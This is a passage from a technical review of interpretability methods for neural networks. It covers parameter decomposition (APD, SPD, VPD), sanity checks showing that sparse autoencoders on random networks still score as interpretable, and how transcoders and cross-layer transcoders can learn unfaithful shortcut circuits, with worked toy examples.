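In the new network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input to another input's set of neurons. The largest output then belonged to the second input in every pair they tried. A description using these sets and only three other numbers came within 13 per cent of the trained network's loss, while the simple strategy's loss was about 28 times as high. These results are much better evidence of computation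 in superposition than a low error alone.

The dispute changes what the earlier tests of APD and SPD can show. The parts these methods found did match the network's weights, but the methods could find 100 parts in the first matrix even if the network did not compute 100 functions. The inputs are sparse, and each one uses its own weights into the neurons, so the matrix would split by input as long as every input had some effect on the neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test decomposition methods on their own network, whose mechanism they now largely understand.

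### Could mechanisms merge?

A sparse dictionary may learn a "blue square" latent because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Parameter decomposition also favors using few parts, and in one respect merging mechanisms is easier there. When a "blue square" latent fires on a blue circle, it adds a square that is not there. A merged pair of mechanisms need not cause this error, because the mechanism for "square" gets no input from a blue circle and so has no effect. Only the requirement that each part be simple discourages the merge.

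APD enforces that demand by penalizing rank. If two mechanisms read from and write to different directions, merging them produces a component of rank 2, and both ranks are penalized even on inputs that need only one mechanism. But if the two are always needed together, merging them doesn't increase the total rank of the active components and leaves one fewer component active, which favors merging.

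SPD allows only rank-one pieces, so it cannot put two such mechanisms into one piece. It can do so if they share a direction. For example, two mechanisms that write along the same direction $u$ combine into

$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^{\top},$$

which still has rank 1.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the piece's reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share a source or a target, so each group can collapse into one piece. The penalty on importance does not prevent this, because an input needs one piece whether or not the circuits are merged.

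Their new method, VPD, therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are important on many inputs. If a piece is fully important on $n$ inputs in a batch, its penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$, which grows slightly faster than $n$. Suppose two mechanisms could merge, and each is necessary on 100 inputs.

| Inputs that need both mechanisms | Penalty for two pieces | Penalty for one merged piece |
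|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,332 | 1,530 |
| 22 | 1,332 | 1,332 |
| 50 | 1,332 | 1,086 |

The new penalty separates mechanisms that rarely act together, as in the network with 64 circuits. Once mechanisms share more than about 22 per cent of their inputs, it favours merging them, as does the ordinary penalty on importance. The threshold varies with how often the mechanisms occur, but the new penalty clearly does not keep mechanisms separate when they often act together.

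Such a merger is sometimes reasonable. If two mechanisms write along the same direction, the next step receives only the sum of their outputs, which doesn't show which mechanism acted. We could then describe the same weights as two mechanisms or as a single mechanism for "cat or car".

Researchers can also merge separate mechanisms when they assemble rank-one pieces into larger components, because they group pieces that tend to be important together. Two mechanisms that always operate at the same time would presumably end up in one group. VPD decides how far to group by seeking the shortest overall description, using a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They mostly interpreted the individual pieces, which they found understandable without grouping.

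### A four-layer language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues then used VPD to decompose the weights of a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. To do this, they also had to strengthen the test of which pieces the model needs.

Braun and colleagues argued that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting because the components must add up to the original weights. The later work gives a counterexample in which every text in the training data has its own component, which produces the right output for that text alone, and one last component makes the sum correct. The result would be a giant table that reveals nothing about the network.

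The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination rules out inventing a separate component for each text, because some of the components invented for other texts could remain switched on and spoil the output. The table of squares met this requirement only because three inputs fit into three dimensions. A matrix that reads 768 numbers can keep at most 768 such entries completely separate, far fewer than the number of different inputs it receives.

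SPD tests random combinations, so it can miss the harmful ones. VPD also searches for the combinations that damage the output most and trains the pieces to withstand them.

VPD split 24 of the model's matrices and ended with about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of them were important at each position in a text. Many of the pieces were easy to name. In one attention layer, for example, one piece responded to "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they helped detect phrases such as "it is". Most pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so analyzing one head at a time would have split them up. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece.

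When VPD was given between half and four times as many pieces to work with, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. In transcoders for the same model, the number of latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the endless splitting seen in sparse dictionaries, though some of its pieces could still be several merged into one.

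The pieces reproduce the model less well than these results might suggest. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. With the others also switched on at random strengths, it did about as well as the original had after 27 per cent. In the search for harmful combinations, the divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.8 after 20 steps but 40 after 320. Some supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal in combination.

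Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination. In a network with superposition, unused circuits always add a little noise, and a long enough search can find a combination in which that noise adds up to a large error. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the combinations researchers would want to try.

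A short list of weights also need not give a simple account of the computation. VPD minimises how much of the weights each input needs, while Chughtai and Bushnaq define a model's features in terms of the simplest graph of the whole network. Building that graph requires knowing how the pieces interact when a neuron's nonlinearity acts on their combined outputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. They also say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece is.

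*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches by learning a sparse dictionary of activations together with a set of rank-one weight components, so that each component is connected to activations that people can inspect. This could make the components easier to name and the method easier to apply to larger models. It may also bring back the bias toward common conjunctions, since part of the training again rewards a sparse description of the activations.

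## Random networks and random dictionaries: interpretable latents without learned computation

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers often have language models name them, then check the names with an *automated interpretability score*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and asked it for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model this description and 100 passages, and asked it to predict which passages activate the latent. Half did, at varying strengths, and the other half were random passages that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

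Using random passages for comparison makes the test lenient. Suppose a latent fires on "the" in topology, which occurs in one passage in 1,000, and its description is just "mathematical prose", which fits one passage in 50. The latent fires in only 5 per cent of mathematical passages, but the second model should still score 0.99, because it should accept all 50 activating passages and only about one of the 50 random ones.

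No step of the procedure involves the network's later layers, so a high score can't show that they use the latent. Researchers had run into the same problem with single neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to images of one class is easy to name, but it isn't necessarily important to the network. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks and found that class selectivity was a poor guide to a neuron's importance. They measured importance by overall accuracy, though, so a selective neuron could matter a great deal for its own class and still seem unimportant. In a network that distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

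### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored the interpretability of latents from networks that had learned little or nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced all the trained weights with random ones. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. They also included a control that fed the network noise, so that a token had no consistent vector.

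They scored 100 latents per SAE in two ways. In *detection*, the judging model predicts whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, it receives a passage with some words highlighted and predicts whether the latent fires on those words. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones, and the SAEs reconstructed both kinds of activations about equally well. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference. The noise control scored poorly, so the procedure can detect whether a latent follows a consistent pattern in the text.

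The scores were also insensitive to the dictionary's quality. On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their usual SAEs, but its latents scored about the same.

A random network can contain nameable latents because random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. If the activations are a sparse sum of directions, multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives

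$$W x = W \sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same strengths $z_i$. An SAE trained on the result can recover the pattern of strengths even though $W$ has learned nothing. Like the curve that a network ignores, the pattern comes from the data.

Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, which breaks this equality. But when Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, the outputs were easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. The same happened with Gaussian noise, so a random network may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues did not establish which effect accounts for the scores.

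### Latents for a single word

Several researchers replied that the scoring procedure explains part of the result. A latent that fires on only one word is the easiest kind to describe, and random networks have many of these. In one random network, for example, a latent fired on "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, devices for practising medical tasks or a make of running shoe. Another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark. Both latents responded to a word's spelling regardless of its meaning.

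Bricken and colleagues had tried a random version of their one-layer model in 2023. They too found many latents for single words, but could not make much sense of the others.

Heap and colleagues measured the difference with an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower interpretability scores. The trained model also had latents for which both were high, meaning that they fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions. An average over all latents hides this difference.

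The reply explains why the scores are so similar and gives a reason to think that training adds something, but the score still isn't evidence that the network uses a latent. The later layers of a trained network could ignore a latent that covers many words and use one that covers a single word, since predicting the next word requires information about the current one.

### Nine per cent of the features

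Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent of the features, or 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

An SAE can explain so much of the variance with so few features because a few common features account for most of the activity. Suppose there are 10,000 features of equal strength, and the $i$-th most common occurs with frequency proportional to $1/i$. The most common 9 per cent then account for about 75 per cent of all occurrences and roughly the same share of the variance. An SAE that recovered these perfectly and missed the rest would get results much like those of the three weaker designs.

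The features in this test occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlated features to be harder to recover. TopK again did best on a second synthetic dataset with correlated, hierarchical features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 90 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

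A latent that points in the right direction may still not activate when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features, each of which had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded dictionary.

### Dictionaries that barely learn

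Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real language models with SAEs in which some weights were fixed at their random starting values or kept close to them. The *frozen decoder* keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value and trains the rest of the SAE. The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine each latent's activation and trains the directions. The *soft-frozen decoder* trains the directions too, but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above.

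The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents. For the probing tests, the researchers chose the one or five latents that best separated examples of a concept from other text and trained a linear probe on them. The editing test, RAVEL, averages a score for changing the intended attribute, such as a city's country, and a score for leaving the other attributes unchanged.

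| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents also had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

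No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every task. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing with one latent but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder shows the opposite pattern. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tasks. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

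The interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder can still learn sensible firing patterns. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore drops when the firing patterns are random, though a surprising number of these latents still match a description.

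"Soft-frozen" also suggests a more random dictionary than the constraint requires. Let $r$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature direction at right angles to it. Training can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f ,$$

which meets the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but a partial match is easy. A cosine of only 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to absorb the S direction.

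A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the maximum possible cosine with $f$ to 0.31. With that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the score for probing with one latent to 0.64, so good scores do not require the larger partial matches.

The high probing scores may result from picking the best of so many latents. Suppose the accuracies of random latents on some concept are independent and spread around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. These dictionaries have 73,728 latents, so the best one would reach about 72 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point without this calculation.

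The editing score has a different weakness, which is that an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. It fails completely on the intended attribute and succeeds completely on the others, and the score averages the two. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on the same layer, and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only one where the trained SAE scores far enough above 0.5 to compare the dictionaries. The frozen decoder achieves about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5 there, the frozen encoder about two thirds, and the soft-frozen decoder all of it.

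### Bad scores or bad dictionaries?

The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In their discussion, Korznikov and colleagues present the results more narrowly, as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and the baselines support this conclusion much better.

Suppose 90 per cent of the latents that later layers use get a high interpretability score, and so do 85 per cent of those that they ignore. If a latent starts with an even chance of being used, a high score raises that chance only to about 51 per cent, so the score is almost worthless as evidence of use. But we can't infer from the 85 per cent how many of a trained SAE's latents later layers ignore.

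TopK recovered features far better than the other designs on artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen versions performed nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simple data. TopK may also recover more features in Gemma, though, and the tests may be unable to detect it.

Some tests separate trained SAEs from random ones. In their work on GPT-2 Small and names such as "Mary" and "John", Makelov and colleagues also tried SAEs with frozen decoders. Shi and colleagues report that these were markedly worse than trained SAEs at changing the model's answer with a few edits. The limit on edits probably matters, because one can build almost any change to the activations from enough random directions. A test that allows many edits therefore does little to distinguish the right directions from random ones.

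Trained and random networks also differ clearly in chess, where researchers know the properties of a position exactly. SAEs captured many more of these properties when trained on a real chess network than on a random one. This comparison tests whether training the network matters, and freezing part of an SAE tests whether training the dictionary matters. Neither test shows that later layers use the latents individually.

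*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several scores against artificial data with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing ranked trained SAEs fairly well. For concepts built at least partly from features that the SAEs had room for, its rank correlation with the recovery of true directions was between 0.48 and 0.87. This is compatible with the results for frozen SAEs, because a score can put trained dictionaries in roughly the right order and still be high for a random one. Trained SAEs also scored almost the same when their latents matched the true features to different degrees. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between latents and their matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

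Another, much less reliable score measures how well deleting latents removes an unwanted association from a probe, such as one between a person's profession and gender. When Chanin tested it on a dictionary of 4,096 true features with exactly correct activations, the dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, so researchers who relied on this score would sometimes have rejected the correct units.

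The automated interpretability score can't be checked this way because artificial activations come with no text to describe, so Chanin could only measure its noise. On one public SAE, two scores had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. By that standard, the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is barely detectable, though the threshold may well differ for the 200 latents that Korznikov and colleagues sampled.

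### Large in the activations, small in effect

Reconstruction is no better a guide to what a network uses, because how much of the activations a feature takes up need not reflect its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, showed that easy features take up more of a network's activations than hard features that matter equally to its task.

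This can happen because later weights can make up for differences in size. Suppose a layer stores an easy feature with strength 3 and a hard one with strength 1, in perpendicular directions, and the next layer multiplies the easy one by 1/3 and the hard one by 1. Both features then have the same effect on the output. If they are equally common, the easy one has nine times the variance, so missing it adds nine times as much to an SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE with too few latents would keep the easy feature and drop the hard one, much as the SAEs of Makelov and colleagues missed the repeated names in their prompts.

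More recent experiments on language models found larger mismatches, two of which Shi and colleagues describe. In one, Gurnee and others (2026) split the vector for a concept into a sum of a few directions that especially affect the model's choice of words, and a remainder. The sum typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with the same part of a second concept's vector brought the second concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, while replacing the remainder did so on 5 per cent. Gurnee and others chose the directions for their effect on the output, which gave the smaller part some advantage, but the remainder still had surprisingly little influence for its size.

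In the other experiment, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Replacing the activations along it with those from other inputs had essentially no effect on the output, except at the first position in a text. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents devoted to this direction, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output.

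## Two small networks whose sparse replacements compute differently

Even an SAE that captured everything a model uses at one layer wouldn't show how the model gets from that layer to the next. To trace a computation, researchers have to follow it through the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain most of its neurons. If one SAE is placed before an MLP layer and another after it, a latent in the first typically affects many neurons, and each neuron's nonlinearity determines how much of the effect passes through. How strongly a latent in the first SAE affects one in the second therefore depends on the input.

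*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one input. A researcher can't tell from that input alone whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution was to replace the layer. A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it receives an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

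$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. The nonlinearity is now inside the transcoder. If we leave attention aside, latent $i$ in one layer contributes

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to latent $j$ in a later layer, where $d_i$ is the direction that the first latent writes and $e_j$ is the direction that the second one reads. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, so researchers can read the connection between the two latents from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one latent's reading direction with the vectors for all the tokens that GPT-2 Small knows. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which identified it as a surname latent before anyone had looked at text that activates it.

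In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Shi and colleagues describe mixed results on overall quality. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the three models Dunefsky and colleagues tried, but did worse when the Gemma Scope developers compared them in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

### Latents that write to many layers

Separate transcoders for each layer tend to produce long chains of near-identical latents, because models often strengthen the same information from one layer to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen latents.

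They avoided such chains with a *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT. Each of its latents reads the activations at one layer, but can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k},$$

where $a^k$ lists the latent activations in layer $k$ and $W^{k\to\ell}$ contains what those latents write to layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The CLT reduced the Copenhagen chain to latents in layer 1. In the comparison that Ameisen and colleagues give, the average path through the computation had a length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

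Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with a CLT produces a *replacement model*. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded very easy predictions.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement match the original model exactly. They fix the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its activations at the values the original model produces on that prompt, then add back the CLT's error at each layer as a constant. All the connections between latents are then linear, so the researchers can draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes.

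One such graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Along a separate path, latents for the approximate size of each number activate latents for sums near 92. Together the two paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92.

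A sparse replacement that exactly matches the model on a prompt could still reach the right outputs through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to approximating a curve near one point, where agreement at that point does not guarantee agreement elsewhere. Differences in the steps are easiest to check for in small networks whose steps researchers know.

### Absolute values and one repeated input

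There is some reason to expect transcoders to find the right steps. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test on a network whose MLP layer writes known directions. Transcoder latents had an average cosine of 0.71 with the true directions, compared with 0.47 for SAE latents. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can reconstruct activations from any convenient set of directions, while a transcoder cannot, because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour on every input.

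A counterexample comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose results Olah calls very preliminary. The network has one layer and computes absolute values with two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i| .$$

Each entry of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs easily finds the two latents for each entry, and these latents are exactly the network's neurons.

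Olah then repeated one particular input throughout the transcoder's training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a new latent, which contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\alpha$ and $b$ are positive numbers. This *datapoint latent* detects $p$ and writes $p$. The latents for the first three entries rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. The network itself does not treat $p$ differently from any other input. If it had memorised $p$, a latent for $p$ would have been correct, and language models probably do memorise some of their training text.

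A datapoint latent forms only if an input recurs in the transcoder's training data and the training rewards sparsity. The datapoint latent then incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than the three latents of the faithful description, just as a "blue square" latent does compared with separate latents for "blue" and "square". Olah found that the share of repeated data multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether the latent formed. We would expect this if the damage on other inputs is roughly constant, because the total reduction in the penalty is proportional to that product.

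In a simplified case that illustrates the damage, the inputs are never negative, so the network just copies them. A replacement could use the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ for the first entry, similar latents for the second and third, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ for $p$.

| First three entries of the input | Network's output | Replacement's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
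| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If few entries are non-zero at once, inputs like the last two are rare, so the replacement's average error stays low despite them.

### Matching Jacobians

The third row of the table suggests a way to detect the problem. The *Jacobian* of a layer at a given input is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. At $p$, for the first three entries, the two Jacobians are

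$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{replacement}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the network, each output depends on one input. In the replacement, each depends on all three, although the outputs at $p$ agree exactly.

Olah's proposed cure, *Jacobian matching*, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the transcoder's loss. In this example the difference is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians for a layer with thousands of dimensions would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector $v$ and penalises

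$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert^2 ,$$

which is cheap to compute and, averaged over many choices of $v$, is proportional to the full penalty. In the toy model this removed the datapoint latent, although the latents for the first three entries were still slightly rotated.

It is sensible to match the Jacobian because it summarises a layer's weights without their arbitrary details. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of the product of each neuron's output and input weights. Reordering the neurons leaves the sum unchanged, and so does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

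A transcoder could still get around an L1 penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents can change the Jacobian while barely activating, so they add little to the penalty. Olah reduced this risk with a penalty that flattens out as activations grow, which makes it closer to a count of active latents.

Superposition is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the other features. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the weak components too. The match should therefore be good but imperfect, and nobody knows how good it should be for a real model.

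In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) flattened the Jacobians of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers and their transcoders into vectors, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between them. Nearly all of the similarity came from latents that closely copied a single neuron's input and output weights. These latents alone reached 0.3, while the others together reached about 0.05.

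Olah's argument about superposition could account for part of the shortfall. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each position, the match was at least as good as the full transcoder's across the late layers. With a trained linear correction to each layer's output, this pruned model also came closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Much of what the transcoders had learned beyond the neurons apparently improved reconstruction without helping to explain the model's behaviour.

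The latents that copy neurons affect the model's performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of such latents from a layer involved in addition cut the model's accuracy on sums from 94 to 31 per cent. But researchers already had the copied neurons before they trained a transcoder. The other latents may combine neurons in useful ways. For example, the transcoders had latents for particular two-word phrases, which no single neuron picked out. Shabalin and Piotrowski were unsure whether the model represents these phrases as units.

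### An XOR circuit without its middle step

Transcoders for single layers at least have to reproduce the network's state after every layer, which limits how far their steps can diverge from the network's own. CLTs have more freedom. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, studied what they do with it in a two-layer network that computes

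$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The researchers set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first layer handle the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$

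$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, the first layer gives $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ because $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $h = 1$ because $d$ is true and $c$ is false. The other two neurons are zero. The second layer adds the four values and subtracts 1, so $i = 1$ and the answer is true. If $c$ were also true, both $h$ and $i$ would be zero.

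Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each represent one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. On the input above, only the latent for that input fires. It writes $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first layer's output and, at the same time, $i = 1$ to the second layer's output.

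The other four latents each detect that one of the XORs is false. On the 12 inputs for which the answer is false, two or three latents fire and their contributions to the answer cancel. So the CLT is a lookup table from inputs to answers. Its graph shows $e$, $h$ and $i$ as results of the same latent, but in the network $e$ and $h$ cause $i$.

A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept the middle step, because its first-layer latents could not contribute to the second layer's output. Its second-layer latents read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the answer was true.

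### Why skipping a step costs less

The CLT's shortcut follows from its sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues used the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\big(c\, \lVert d_j \rVert\, a_j\big),$$

where $a_j$ is a latent's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert d_j \rVert$ is the length of everything the latent writes to all layers, joined into one long vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers has a total length of $\sqrt{N}$. Using separate latents for each layer would give $N$. TopK designs only count how many latents are active, so with them the extra writing is free.

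On the input traced above, a replacement that followed the network's steps would need three latents, for $e$, $h$ and $i$. If each writes one unit, their lengths add up to 3. The lookup latent writes all three units, with a length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Because the tanh function levels off for large values, the single latent's sparsity penalty can fall further, towards a third of the total for the three. The penalty therefore favours conjunctions in CLTs, as in SAEs, but here the merged latent also spans a step of the computation.

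One objection is that shortcuts should be unattractive because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. If the toy network combined $n$ XORs instead of two, it would need $2n + 1$ neurons, while a lookup table would need $2^n$ latents just for the inputs where the answer is true.

| Number of XORs | Neurons in the two-step network | Lookup latents for true answers |
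|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 |

The sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active. The lookup table still activates only one for each true input, so the penalty never discourages it, but the size of the dictionary does limit it. Lange and colleagues accept that complete lookup tables may be impossible in larger problems, which could force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. A large CLT might still have room for the most common cases.

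They suggest a separate penalty on what a latent writes to each layer, so that the total penalty for writing to $N$ layers is about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. One reader had already tried this on CLTs for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. The replacement could still skip a step within that range, but a latent in the first layer could not write the answer in the last layer.

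### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If CLTs skip steps in language models, early latents should account for a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 latents per layer and compared it with per-layer transcoders trained under otherwise matched conditions. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance does not come from the model's activations.

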